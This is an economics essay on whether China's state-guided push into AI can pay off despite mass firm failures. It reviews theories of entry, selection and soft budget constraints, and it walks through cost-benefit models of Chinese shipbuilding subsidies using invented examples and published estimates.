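# Can a State-Guided Push into AI Pay Off When Most of the Firms Fail?

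## The argument, and four ways to measure whether it pays off

Industrial policy covers public measures that aim to change what an economy produces. In a state-guided push, which is one form of it, a government names a priority industry and steers public and private money into it, while the firms in that industry still compete with one another. China has done this with ships, solar panels, electric cars and computer chips, and has treated AI as a strategic technology since 2017. A push tends to draw in far more firms than the industry can support, and most of them fail. Economists, investors and Chinese officials disagree about whether the few that survive are worth what the state spent on all of them.

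Leia Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (2026), defends the policy while granting most of what its critics say. Her essay appeared in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, and draws on interviews with venture capitalists and startup staff in China. One investor compared the AI market to a children's game in which players pass a flower around while a drum beats, and whoever holds it when the drum stops loses. She takes the comparison seriously. Valuations have run ahead of revenues, money has crowded into a few subsectors, and worried financiers point to roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that dissolved or deregistered within two years. (That figure must rest on a loose definition of an AI company. The newspaper Securities Daily, in *多地发布“十五五”专项规划* (2026), reported a state research institute's count of just over 6,600 in existence in June 2026.)

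She thinks these symptoms show that the policy is working. When Beijing names a sector, provinces, private investors and founders all rush into it, and firms end up selling nearly the same product. That produces overcapacity, meaning that firms can make more than they can sell at a price that covers their costs. Chinese commentators call the resulting competition, in which everyone works harder for shrinking returns, involution (neijuan). Investors lose money, but prices drop, products improve quickly and the technology spreads. Firms that survive at home then look for customers abroad. Her precedent is electric cars, where about 500 ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 later closed. In 2025 BYD, one of the survivors, sold 38% more battery cars than Tesla. She sees the same pattern starting in AI, where Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone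 can download and run) made up about 41% of downloads on the sharing site Hugging Face in March 2026. She calls the system "largely inefficient" at earning returns but "remarkably effective" so far at industrialising a technology.

The essay is weakest on what would have happened without the policy. Leia Wang writes that the funding "counterfactually propelled" parts of the AI industry forward, but her evidence is mostly about timing. For example, the robot maker Unitree raised nearly 1 billion yuan after the industry ministry published guidelines on humanoid robots in November 2023. AI funding was rising worldwide in those years, so the timing can't separate the policy's effect from the global trend.

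The economist Yanliang Miao, in *China's Emerging Economic Engine* (2026), an article in the IMF's magazine, describes a similar pattern in electric cars but gives subsidies less of the credit. China had 487 makers in 2018, and about one in ten was still selling passenger cars by 2023. He argues that the survivors succeeded through scale, fast iteration and good engineering rather than continued protection. Early public support went to buyers of any brand of car, and Tesla's Shanghai factory was among the largest recipients of subsidies from 2016 to 2022. He also worries that unless Chinese households earn and spend more, the country may have to sell its excess output to trading partners who are less and less willing to take it.

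In *The Real China Model* (2025), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Dan Wang and Arthur Kroeber put the state's support at one to two percent of GDP a year. They call the policy wildly successful and credit above all China's "deep infrastructure", by which they mean the power grid, the digital networks and an industrial workforce of more than 70 million people who know how to make things. They concede that subsidies have fed corruption and kept less efficient firms in business far longer than a freer market would. But they think Beijing's main goal is self-sufficiency and technological progress, and that its leaders accept slower growth to achieve it.

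On the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*, Kroeber likened China to a giant venture capital fund that backs every plausible winner, so that "the successes will pay for the failures." The host asked how much of the estimated $200–300 billion in support for electric cars had been necessary. Even Kroeber, one of the policy's better-informed admirers, answered that China probably didn't need to spend that much, and said "maybe, maybe not" about whether a smaller sum would have done the same.

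### Four steps that can be checked

Without the metaphors, the argument is a chain of four claims:

1. Public money draws many more firms into the industry than would have entered without it.
2. Competition removes the weak ones.
3. The survivors are better than the firms that would have emerged anyway.
4. The survivors are worth more than everything the state spent, including what went to the losers.

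Hardly anyone disputes that public money brings in firms. An entry subsidy is public support, such as free land or a state equity stake, that makes it cheaper to start a firm in an industry. In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used language models to read three million Chinese government documents from 2000 to 2022 and matched them to company records. They found that more firms entered the industries that governments targeted. The productivity of firms in those industries also rose on average, but only briefly.

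Getting rid of the weak firms is harder. Competition lets better firms grow and drives worse ones out, a process economists call selection. It works only if someone is willing to let firms fail, and a city that gave a factory its land and relies on its jobs and taxes may not be. When managers expect the state to rescue them, they face what economists call a soft budget constraint, and selection weakens. Firms that should have closed keep cutting prices to hold their market share, which reduces the profits that better firms would have spent on research.

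The survivors will be better than the firms that would have emerged anyway only if the push changes something lasting. It might do so through learning by doing, where costs fall because a firm or industry has produced more, or through spillovers, benefits that pass to others who did not pay for them. The standard example of a spillover is an engineer who trains at a failed startup and takes the knowledge to a rival. If Dan Wang and Kroeber are right that the grid and the workforce matter most, though, some of today's leaders might have appeared with far less money to help firms enter, which makes their essay harder to cite in defence of subsidising hundreds of firms.

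The last claim depends on total gains and losses, so the number of failures doesn't settle it. A venture fund can lose money on most of its investments and still do well, under conditions that a state may or may not meet. The calculation also has to include what the money and people would have produced elsewhere. Economists call it misallocation when capital and labour are used in firms or industries where they produce less than they could in others.

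### How a push works in China

A push starts when Beijing marks a sector as strategic, using set phrases in five-year plans and in the published accounts of leadership meetings. Leia Wang gives "strategic emerging industries" and "new quality productive forces" as examples. Investors and officials screen projects for those phrases. Provinces and cities then write their own plans and compete to attract firms.

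Local governments issue most industrial policy documents. Of the 768,387 that Fang and colleagues identified, provinces issued 45%, cities 39%, and counties and townships 3%, while the central government issued 13%. The count gives a minor city notice the same weight as a national plan, so it measures activity and is a poor guide to power or money. Central documents rely more on market access rules and regulation, which appear in 42% of them. Fiscal subsidies appear in 48% of city documents, compared with 25% of central ones, and cities also offer help with labour costs, infrastructure and cheap land. Local governments favour tools that make entry easier in young industries, and move toward research support and supply chains as an industry matures. Besides offering subsidies, the state invests through government guidance funds, which buy stakes in firms in priority industries, usually through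 other funds.

Local officials have personal reasons to join in. *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary of the same research by SCCEI, a Stanford centre on China's economy, explains that superiors judge officials partly on investment, industrial upgrading and tax revenue, and compare them with their peers in neighbouring cities. Officials also change posts every three to five years, so they want results they can show soon. Fang and colleagues found that cities copy their provinces' choice of sectors, that poorer cities copy more, and that the copying has increased since about 2013. New leaders often bring priorities from their previous post.

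A recent case is the "low-altitude economy" of drones, air taxis and small aircraft. Qin Xin'an (2026), in *257座城市要搞低空经济，怎么看？*, a comment for the business outlet Yicai, cites a study of 291 city plans for 2026 to 2030, of which 257 include the sector, up from 23 in the previous round. Qin argues that cities follow central signals because ignoring one could hurt them in the next contest for resources and in their officials' assessments, while following it at least lets them appear to keep up. The same study found that cities had replaced about half of their priority industries in five years, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the state supports its chosen industries patiently.

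AI shows the same convergence. Economic Information Daily found in *解码省级“十五五”规划纲要* (2026) that all 31 provincial plans for the period mention AI and computing power, and 30 mention large models. Its reporters see a division of labour among the provinces. Guizhou plans to sell computing power, Anhui plans to make chips for cars, and Guangxi is building a centre for AI cooperation with Southeast Asia. Every province has chosen to take part in AI, but they won't necessarily all build the same thing.

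### Four yardsticks

People who argue about whether a push "paid off" often mean different things by it. Four measures cover most of what they mean.

The narrowest measure is the return to the state, or to the investors who put money in alongside it. It compares the cash that comes back, such as dividends, proceeds from selling shares and extra tax, with the cash that went out.

A wider measure is the added profit of domestic firms per unit of subsidy, counting all the country's firms in the industry, whoever owns them. Researchers often report it as a gross return on subsidy, the gain from a policy divided by its cost, so a figure below 100% means the policy cost more than it yielded on that measure. The count must exclude business stealing between domestic firms, where one firm's gain in sales is only another's loss, but it includes sales that a Chinese firm takes from a Korean one.

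Economists usually prefer to measure the total gain to the country's residents. This measure adds what buyers at home save through lower prices and any benefits that spill over into other industries, then subtracts the subsidies. It should also subtract the cost of misallocation, which shows up as lower total factor productivity, the output an economy gets per combined unit of labour and capital. Some costs don't appear in a subsidy budget. The Lowy Institute's *Fighting China’s subsidies means copying China’s economic model* argues that Chinese households pay for cheap industrial credit through low interest on their deposits and low wages.

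The fourth measure is industrial or strategic position, meaning market share, technology and the ability to do without foreign suppliers. Admirers of the model mostly have this measure in mind. *How China’s Economic Model Sparks a Rethink About Global Competition* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, describes China as "accepting waste as the cost of capability." A policy can hardly fail this measure, since enough money will buy some market share in almost anything. It is a useful test only if someone says what the position is worth, or what else the same money would have bought.

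An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a government spends 10 billion yuan to create 50 makers of warehouse robots, and 45 of them fail. Chinese robot firms as a group earn 6 billion more in profit than they would have without the policy, counting subsidies as income and including the failed firms' losses. The state gets 3 billion of that back as tax and dividends. Engineers from the failed firms bring other industries a benefit of 1 billion. Cheaper robots save buyers 7 billion, and China's share of the world market rises from 5% to 40%. The result for Chinese residents depends on how much of the 7 billion goes to buyers in China.

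| Yardstick | Robots sold at home | Most robots exported, so home buyers save only 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the public purse | 3 of 10 billion back (30%) | 30% |
| Added domestic profit per unit of subsidy | 6 of 10 billion (60%) | 60% |
| Total gain to residents | 6 + 7 + 1 − 10 = +4 billion | 6 + 2 + 1 − 10 = −1 billion |
| Industrial position | 5% to 40% of the world market | 5% to 40% |

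If the robots are sold at home, the policy loses money for the state and fails on profit, but still leaves the country better off. If they are sold abroad, foreign buyers get most of the savings and residents end up poorer, even though the market share looks just as impressive. Miao's worry about exports matters because the overseas success that defenders cite as proof can turn a gain for residents into a loss.

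Real industries can also do well by one measure and badly by another. *Wins and Losses*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the 2023 version of a study of Chinese shipbuilding that put the gross return at 18%, meaning that domestic firms' lifetime profit gains equaled 18% of total subsidies. CSIS adds that the policy still built a larger industry and displaced foreign competitors.

### Who doubts it

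Copying between cities is one reason for doubt. Follower cities that imitate early movers attract smaller and less productive firms, according to SCCEI's summary, and policy tools that encourage broad entry are associated with declines in productivity. Fang and colleagues also found that as cities' policies grew more alike, firms traded more within their own city. That looks like local protection, which keeps weak firms alive. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, found that top-down industrial policies tend to fit local conditions poorly and do less for industrial growth. Competition among local officials distorts policy too, but they estimate that China's losses from centralisation have significantly outweighed its gains. *Why Viral Western Takes Still Misunderstand China's Political Economy* (The Diplomat, 2025), a critique of Dan Wang's picture of China, argues that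 local governments no longer compete by trying different strategies, since nearly all of them offer subsidies and land to the same industries.

Chinese officials and executives have said similar things. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the rush of near-identical language models "a significant waste of resources," and Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition. The national planning agency has warned local governments against blindly following trends since at least August 2025, according to *防止盲目跟风* (2026) on Beijing Daily's website. In November 2026, a deputy head of the financial regulator called global AI investment "overly concentrated," according to AsiaOne's *AI investment is becoming overly concentrated, Chinese official says* (2026). These criticisms do not mean China has abandoned the model. The Party and the cabinet issued guidelines in October that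 told officials to avoid "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech sectors but also called for breakthroughs in AI and more computing power, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026).

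## Why many failures can add up to a gain, and when they do not

Kroeber's comparison of China to a venture capital fund relies on a pattern that economists have measured in many settings, in which a few projects produce most of the value. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) compared eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities, and found that the top 10% of cases captured between 48% and 93% of the total return. They concluded that many economic failures are not enough reason to judge a technology programme poorly, because the few big successes matter more.

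Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, found that the most valuable tenth of 772 German patents accounted for 88% of their total value. The top tenth accounted for 62% and 59% of the value in two samples of venture-backed startups, and about half among new drugs. They also calculated the return on a hypothetical $1,000 investment in each of 110 venture-backed high-technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986, with the money held in the NASDAQ index until each company listed. By the end of 1995, the portfolio would have been worth $534,580, about 7% more than if all the money had stayed in the index.

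Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen accounted for 39% of that total. The other 107 companies would have finished a third behind the index. The original search had also missed Microsoft, and including it would have put the portfolio 31% ahead.

When one company can change the result that much, spreading the money more widely doesn't remove the risk. Scherer and colleagues described the most valuable cases with a Pareto distribution, in which the number of cases worth at least V is proportional to V^(−a). If a is below 1, the average never settles on a fixed value, however many cases are added, because the next one can outweigh all the others. It was below 1 in ten of their twelve samples. The Pareto case is an extreme, since a log-normal distribution, whose average does settle, usually fits the complete samples better. Still, Scherer and Harhoff concluded that even a large programme keeps much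 of its risk.

In an invented example, a government draws 100 firms into an industry at a cost of 1 billion yuan each. Five succeed, and each is worth 30 billion to the country. The country spends 100 billion and gets 150 billion, a gain of 50 billion despite 95 failures. But if each firm has an independent 5% chance of success, there is about a one-in-four chance of three or fewer winners, which would be worth at most 90 billion, less than the country spent. Because luck can make a sensible push lose money or a foolish one look brilliant, the result in a single industry is weak evidence about the policy.

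### Why a state would pay for the attempts

Private investors already make bets like these. According to *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Thought Economics' summary of a Harvard working paper, about 55% of the startups that received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss. Investors still went on funding new ones. So skewed returns alone don't give a government a reason to invest, and it needs to find some value that private investors can't collect.

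Hausmann and Rodrik (2002), in *Economic Development as Self-Discovery*, start from the observation that nobody knows in advance which goods a developing country can make cheaply. The first firm to grow cut flowers or write software for export finds out by trying. If it fails, it bears the loss, and if it succeeds, others copy it and compete away the profit. A patent protects the inventor of a new good, but not the firm that discovers that an existing good can be made profitably in a new country.

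Their model has three periods. In the first, each entrepreneur picks a good, hires workers and learns how productive the country is at making it. In the second, those with good results sell without local rivals. In the third, imitators arrive, everyone moves to the best good that anyone found, and the extra profits disappear. If imitators came at once, nobody would invest. If they took very long, too many entrepreneurs would invest in pursuit of monopoly profits. When the head start is short, too few entrepreneurs invest, and too many mediocre goods stay in production until the imitators arrive.

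Hausmann and Rodrik treat each good's productivity as a random number between 0 and 1, so the expected best result of m attempts is m/(1+m). Most of the benefit comes from the first few attempts, since the expected best result is 0.5 with one attempt, 0.9 with nine, and 0.99 with 99.

These are attempts to make different goods. In the model, all firms that make the same good are equally productive, so a second firm making it adds no knowledge. The argument supports public funding for a variety of goods, but not for the fiftieth maker of one product. Hausmann and Rodrik want public money concentrated on the first entrants. They even defend a rule, once common at Latin American development banks, that a firm could get a loan only if no other domestic supplier existed. Chinese cities that copy their provinces' choice of sectors are doing nearly the opposite.

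A defender of the Chinese approach could reply that firms in a young technology differ in their designs and methods as well as their products. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, whose working paper is the source of the 55% figure, describe competition between startups as an economy-wide experiment. Customers choose the best approach, as they did when Google overtook earlier search engines. That reply is fair as long as the firms are trying different things.

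Hausmann and Rodrik also advise governments to encourage entry first and push out unproductive firms later. South Korea's government controlled the commercial banks and froze credit to badly run business groups. Only three of the ten largest groups of 1965 were still among the ten largest a decade later. In the 1950s Taiwan gave textile firms inputs, working capital and protection from imports, then restricted entry and tried to push out weak firms. Latin American governments also promoted industry but imposed little discipline, so many unproductive firms survived alongside the good ones. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. Hausmann and Rodrik admit that direct evidence is hard to find, because the problem they describe consists of firms that never started.

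Wei, Wei and Xu (2017), in *Sizing up Market Failures in Export Pioneering Activities*, looked for such evidence in Chinese customs records. They studied a smaller kind of discovery, the first sale of an electronics product to a country where China had not sold it before. For the market to lack a pioneer it should have, discovery must cost more than any single firm expects to earn from it, or some firm would pay for it anyway. It must also cost less than all the firms together expect to earn, or it would not be worth paying for.

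They estimated that pioneers paid between $0.5 million and $1.2 million that later exporters avoided, so the spillover is real. But in a country of China's size, it rarely left a product without a pioneer. In their simulations, no firm found pioneering worthwhile 71% of the time with 10 potential exporters, 31% with 45, and 5% or less with 100 or more. The average product in their data had 394 Chinese exporters.

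I would not apply this result to a chip factory, where a first attempt costs far more than a million dollars. Wei and colleagues found that higher discovery costs make missing pioneers more likely. The result also depends on the pioneer keeping some advantage over imitators. When Wei and colleagues removed that advantage, missing pioneers became a much more serious problem, even for large countries. The discovery argument is therefore strongest for expensive ventures that rivals can quickly copy, and weakest for cheap ones in crowded fields.

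### Why too many firms may enter without any help

Mankiw and Whinston (1986) showed in *Free entry and social inefficiency* that free entry often attracts too many firms when they must pay set-up costs, although economists usually presume that it is good for efficiency. Suppose a tenth maker of warehouse robots spends 10 million yuan to set up and then earns 10 million above its running costs. It breaks even, so it enters. But if 7 million of those earnings come from customers who would otherwise have bought a rival's robots, the economy has spent 10 million to gain 3 million. Rivals bear the loss of that 7 million, known as business stealing, so it doesn't deter the entrant.

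They express the value of one more firm as:

W′(N) = π + N × (P − c′) × dq/dN

Here W′(N) is what another firm adds to total welfare when there are N firms, and π is its profit. P − c′ is the price minus the cost of making one more unit, and dq/dN is the change in each existing firm's output when a new firm enters. Firms keep entering until π falls to zero. The rest of the formula is negative, because entry makes existing firms sell less of a product priced above the cost of making one more unit. The last firms to enter therefore make the economy poorer.

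In a simple market with identical products, seven firms enter when three would be best, thirteen when five would be best, and twenty-six when eight would be best. The extra firms waste only 7.8%, 5.2% and 3.8%, respectively, of the most that buyers and sellers could gain. The waste can approach half of that amount when firms avoid competing on price, because each new firm then adds set-up costs but no output.

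The result can fail when new firms offer different products, because buyers gain value that the firms don't collect as profit, and this can outweigh business stealing. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) extended the finding to some industries with economies of scale, but also showed that too few firms enter when a newcomer expands its rivals' business. Mankiw and Whinston also assume that firms know their costs from the start, so nobody in their model learns anything from entry. The formula counts every seller's losses, but a government that cares only about its own residents would ignore sales taken from foreign firms, which makes extra entry easier to defend in an export industry.

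In the 100-firm example, if half of the winners' 150 billion is business taken from other domestic firms, the new value is 75 billion, and the gain of 50 billion becomes a loss of 25 billion.

### When only one success matters

In some markets one good product can serve everyone, and a second success adds little. Suppose the prize is 150 billion yuan however many firms succeed, and each entrant still costs 1 billion and has a 5% chance, independently of the others. If n firms have already entered, another one helps only if all of them fail and it succeeds, so it adds 150 × 0.05 × 0.95^n billion yuan in expected value. That stays above its cost of 1 billion until 40 firms have entered.

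| Entrants | Chance of at least one success | Expected prize (billion yuan) | Cost (billion yuan) | Net (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 60 | 10 | +50 |
| 40 | 87% | 131 | 40 | +91 |
| 100 | 99% | 149 | 100 | +49 |
| 149 | over 99.9% | 150 | 149 | +1 |
| 100 that make only 20 different bets | 64% | 96 | 100 | −4 |

Ten firms do about as well as a hundred. The row with 149 entrants shows the outcome without any subsidy if the successful firms split the whole prize. Firms keep entering as long as their expected share covers their costs, and together they spend almost as much as the prize is worth. An entry subsidy would only increase this waste.

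If imitators leave the successful firms with a tenth of the value, a lone entrant that spends 1 billion can expect to get back 0.75 billion, so no firm enters. This is the problem Hausmann and Rodrik describe, and a subsidy would help. If the successful firms keep about 31% of the value, the market attracts the right number of firms, 40, by itself. Much of the disagreement between the two theories is about how much of an innovation's value the innovator keeps, which varies between industries.

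The last row shows the effect of copying. If 100 firms pursue only 20 distinct approaches, firms that share an approach succeed or fail together, so the country pays for 100 attempts but has only 20 separate chances of success. Investors cause the same problem when they crowd into the same kind of AI company.

### When the losers stay

The argument so far assumes that failed firms close and cost nothing more. Venture funds can ensure this because they pay in rounds and can refuse the next round to a company that disappoints. Firms with a soft budget constraint, a term coined by the Hungarian economist János Kornai, don't face that threat because they can expect a rescue. The rescue can be a cash grant, a forgiven tax bill or a loan that a bank keeps renewing. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) examined Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, the socialist economies that first tried some decentralisation.

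Firms that expect a rescue respond less to prices and may ask for more investment than they would risk with their own money, so some damage happens before any rescue. In the original example, if local governments keep all 95 losers alive for three years at 0.2 billion yuan each a year, the cost is 57 billion. That turns the gain of 50 billion into a loss of 7 billion, not counting the harm to better firms.

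A government that can't let firms fail could try to choose them more carefully at the start. In *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998), an investor who can commit to cutting off money can back many projects and drop the bad ones later. One who can't commit is better off having a bureaucracy screen projects beforehand, but officials then reject some promising ideas and delay innovation. China's October 2026 guidelines against "swarm-like" rushes involve this trade-off. They may keep out weak firms, but officials have to judge an industry when they know least about it.

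### What failed firms leave behind

Failed firms can also benefit the rest of their industry. In *Is failure good?*, Knott and Posen (2005) studied American banking and found that failed firms lowered the rest of the industry's costs by more, on average, than they themselves lost. According to *Business failures good for the economy*, in the University of Michigan's newspaper, the University Record, each entrant that failed between 1984 and 1997 cut the survivors' costs by an average of 1.3% a year, worth more than $7 million in total. New rivals pushed established banks to become more efficient and were also a source of knowledge and trained employees.

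Banking is a favorable case, though. The nearly 800 new banks that failed earned an average profit of more than $15 million. "On average, failed entrants in commercial banking incur no private losses," Posen said. There is less reason to expect spillovers to cover the cost of a robot startup that spends its grant and closes without a product.

### Five conditions to test

The last cost is misallocation. If the five winners take ten years to reach their full value, turning 100 billion yuan into 150 billion is a return of about 4.1% a year. The same money invested at 5% a year would have grown to 163 billion. Raising the money through taxes also discourages some work and investment.

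These are the five conditions for a push to pay off, and the invented examples give a break-even point for each. The row on different bets uses the example with a single prize of 150 billion, and the other rows use the example with 100 firms and five winners.

| Condition | Break-even point | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The winners' value is new | Two-thirds of it must be new | Sales and profits taken from other domestic firms |
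| Losers really exit | Within about 2.6 years, at 0.2 billion yuan each a year | Closures, and public support for firms that lose money |
| Firms make different bets | 100 firms must be worth at least 22 independent attempts | How similar their products and methods are |
| Failed firms create spillovers | 0.26 billion yuan per failure, if only half of the winners' value is new | Costs, hiring and technology at the firms that remain |
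| The money has no better use | Other uses return less than 4.1% a year, over ten years | Output in the industries that lost capital and staff |

Each break-even point assumes that nothing else goes wrong, but smaller problems add up. If only 80% of the winners' value is new and the losers stay for one extra year, the gain falls from 50 billion yuan to 1 billion.

### Why counting survivors proves nothing

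Scherer and colleagues followed 110 companies, with $1,000 set aside for each. By the end of 1995, the full portfolio, including companies that rivals had bought or exchanges had delisted, had grown 4.9-fold. The index had grown 4.6-fold, and the difference was too small to be statistically significant. The money in the 52 companies still trading had grown about eightfold. Judging startups by those companies alone, an error called survivorship bias, would have made them look like a superb investment.

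Including the failures fixes only part of the problem, because nobody can see which firms would have existed without the policy. In the example of 100 firms and five winners, the same five survivors and 95 failures could mean a gain or a loss. If no firm would have entered without the push, it created all five winners and the country gained 50 billion yuan. If 30 firms would have entered anyway, including four of the five winners, the push added 70 firms at a cost of 70 billion yuan and one winner worth 30 billion, a loss of 40 billion.

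The same bias affects the choice of industries to discuss. People cite electric cars because China succeeded in them, and they seldom mention a push that produced no lasting gain. A fair test would examine what became of every industry the government named.

Researchers have two main ways to estimate what would have happened without government support. They can compare industries or cities that received support with similar ones that didn't, although governments often choose industries that were already growing. Or they can fit a model of how firms in one industry decide to enter, invest and leave, then run it again without the subsidies.

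## Two full cost-benefit models: shipbuilding and solar panels

To simulate an industry without its subsidies, economists first need firms' costs, which nobody observes directly. They estimate the costs under which real firms' choices would make sense. Then they remove the subsidies from the model, simulate the firms' choices again, and compare the outcomes with and without subsidies.

Economists have built full cost-benefit models of two Chinese industrial pushes. They estimated that shipbuilding subsidies returned 0.18 yuan for each yuan spent, while solar subsidies returned 1.65. Much of that gap exists because the two models measure different things.

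### How a shipyard decides

*Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) studies shipbuilding because it is a classic target of industrial policy. China made less than 10% of the world's ships around 2000. The five-year plan for 2006–2010 named shipbuilding a strategic industry, and twelve provinces gave it priority in their own plans. Support included cheap coastal land, quick licences, low-interest loans, cheap steel and financing for ship buyers. During the boom, more than 30 new yards opened in China each year, compared with one or two in Japan and in South Korea. China became the largest shipbuilder in 2009, just after ship prices collapsed, and the government stopped accepting applications for new yards the same year.

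The data cover 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards from 1998 to early 2014. They include each yard's orders every quarter and, for Chinese yards, the value of its capital. In the model, time also runs in quarters, and each yard goes through the same decisions:

1. It chooses how many tons to build. It expands until one more ton would add as much to its costs as to its revenue, or P + q × dP/dq = MC. Here P is the ship price, q is the yard's output, dP/dq is how much the price falls when the yard builds one more ton, and MC is the cost of that ton.
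2. It learns how much it could get by closing and selling up. It leaves if that amount is more than it expects to earn by staying.
3. If it stays, it decides how much to invest, which lowers its future building costs.

Outside investors decide separately whether to open a yard. They open one if the cost of opening it is less than the profit they expect over its lifetime.

Barwick and colleagues also included costs that a yard pays whether or not it has work, such as land and managers' wages, which most studies leave out. They estimate these costs at 15 million yuan a quarter, about 12% of profit on average. The costs matter because yards often go months without an order. In a slump, a yard may sit idle for years because its owners hope that prices will recover.

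### Subsidies that nobody published

No public record shows how much support the yards received, so Barwick and colleagues inferred it by estimating how far the cost of building ships must have fallen to explain what the yards did. Suppose two similar yards face the same ship and steel prices, one in 2005 and one in 2007, and the 2007 yard builds far more. Its costs must have been lower, and the model estimates by how much.

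By this method, production support was worth 14–18% of the average ship price between 2006 and 2008, and less after that. Investment support covered 27% of the basic cost of new capital from 2006 to 2008 and 46% from 2009. Entry subsidies covered 51–64% of the cost of opening a yard, with the lowest share in Liaoning province and the highest in Jiangsu.

Any other change that made Chinese yards cheaper to run after 2006 would look like a subsidy. Barwick and colleagues checked for this by comparing Chinese yards with Japanese and South Korean ones, allowing for a general time trend, and leaving out new yards, which might have had better equipment. The production estimates stayed similar, and one check made them somewhat larger.

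The estimate of entry subsidies is less certain because it is based on the number of new yards that expected profits can't explain. If investors in a boom were too optimistic about ship prices, the model would count some of that optimism as a subsidy. The total comes to about 3 billion yuan per new yard, roughly the model's estimate of what a whole yard was worth.

### What 624 billion yuan bought

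Support between 2006 and 2013 totaled 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), equal to 46% of the industry's revenue in those years. Entry subsidies made up 431 billion yuan, production subsidies 156 billion and investment subsidies 37 billion.

| 2006–2013 | With subsidies | Simulated without subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| New Chinese yards | 143 | 64 |
| Chinese yards that closed | 38 | 43 |
| Investment by Chinese yards | 80 billion yuan | 33 billion yuan |
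| China's share of the world market | 42% | 29% |
| South Korea's share | 39% | 48% |
| Japan's share | 20% | 23% |

The subsidies more than doubled the number of yards that opened, but they also weakened selection. Fewer yards closed because production and investment support kept unprofitable ones going.

About 70% of China's extra output replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built, and only 30% added to the world's total. Those rivals lost 144 billion yuan in profit. Chinese yards' own gross profit, their revenue minus production costs, rose by only 153 billion yuan over the period, even though taking so much business from foreign rivals should have made the policy look good for China.

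Much of the benefit went to shipowners. The extra supply cut prices after 2009 by about 17% for bulk carriers, 15% for tankers and 4% for containerships, and shipowners worldwide gained 290 billion yuan. Chinese shipowners placed under 10% of orders in 2010–2013, so most of that gain went abroad.

Because a yard built in 2007 can still earn money decades later, Barwick and colleagues ran the simulation to 2050. With future amounts discounted, Chinese yards earn 1,085 billion yuan in net profit over that period with the subsidies and 950 billion without them. The subsidies cost 770 billion in total, more than the 624 billion spent by 2013, because production and investment support never ends in the simulation. They therefore add 135 billion in profit, a gross return of 18%.

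The profit figure already counts the subsidies as income to the yards. If the yards had kept all the money as profit, the return would have been 100%. Instead they spent most of it on high-cost production and passed some to customers through lower prices. Adding the gains of Chinese shipowners raises the return only to 24%. The calculation leaves out the costs of raising the money through taxes.

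The estimate for entry support is shaky, but a lower figure wouldn't make the policy pay off. Even if entry support had cost the state nothing and the yards' added profit were the same, the return would still be only 135 ÷ 339, or 40%.

### Why money for entry did worst

Barwick and colleagues also simulated each kind of subsidy on its own.

| Subsidy | Added profit per yuan | Added revenue per yuan | Share going to yards more efficient than the median |
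|---|---|---|---|
| Investment only | 0.74 | 1.53 | 68% |
| Production only | 0.50 | 1.53 | 82% |
| Entry only | 0.32 | 0.66 | 49% |
| All three together | 0.18 | 0.72 | |

On this measure, an entry subsidy to a yard that would have opened anyway isn't wasted, because it becomes profit. The damage comes from yards that open only because of the subsidy. Their high costs use up the money, and the ships they build lower the price that every other yard receives.

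Production and investment subsidies favour better yards without anyone having to pick them, because yards that build and invest more collect more. They also help yards grow to an efficient size. Building several ships at once is much cheaper per ship, and an extra 100,000 tons of waiting orders, adjusted for ship complexity, cut the cost of the next ton by 13% to 30%. An entry subsidy, by contrast, creates another small yard with a short order book. The new yards were idle more often than yards that existed before 2005 (74% against 56%) and were less likely to invest (61% against 72%).

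Each subsidy performs better alone than all three do together. The entry subsidy attracts weak yards, which then collect the other two subsidies, and these help them stay open. The number of active Chinese yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020, so weak yards were eventually weeded out, but more than a decade after the money was spent.

### Better timing and better targets

China gave out 90% of its shipbuilding support between 2006 and 2008, when ship prices were rising. Barwick and colleagues modeled spending a smaller budget, on production and investment only, either in those boom years or in the slump from 2009 to 2013. The same budget would have returned 38% in the boom and 70% in the slump.

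These are gross returns, although the paper's text describes them as net. The calculation divides added profit by the subsidy, as it does for the 18%. A net return of 70% would mean that yards gained 1.70 yuan for each yuan of support, which would make subsidies in a slump an excellent investment. Because the return is gross, yards gained only 0.70 yuan, so even the well-timed subsidy lost 0.30 yuan of every yuan on this measure.

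The timing of subsidies matters for two reasons. First, yards are already busy in a boom, so extra output requires overtime, rushed investment and the use of the worst facilities, while in a slump subsidies put idle docks back to work. Second, high-cost yards are less likely to be operating in a slump, so less of the money reaches them.

Subsidies with an end date also did better. In a version of the model with steady demand and no entry subsidies, permanent support returned 47%, while support from 2006 to 2013 returned 55%. Limiting the temporary support to the 50 most profitable yards raised the return to 75%. The best length was three to five years, because shorter programmes left yards too little time to invest and longer ones attracted and protected weak yards. This supports Hausmann and Rodrik's advice in the previous section to encourage firms early and discipline them later, except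 that for ships even the early encouragement was a poor investment.

From 2013 the Chinese government tried to target its support by publishing a "White List" of yards that met its standards and giving them priority for subsidies and bank loans. Barwick and colleagues compared 56 yards on the list with the 56 their model ranked most profitable, and only 31 appeared on both. State-owned yards made up 65% of the government's choices and 55% of the model's. Supporting the model's 56 yards would have returned 71%, compared with 37% for supporting every yard.

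I'd treat those figures as an upper limit, because a simulation can rank yards by expected profit, while an official has to rely on reports from yards that want the money and local governments that want the jobs. No design that Barwick and colleagues tested reached 100%.

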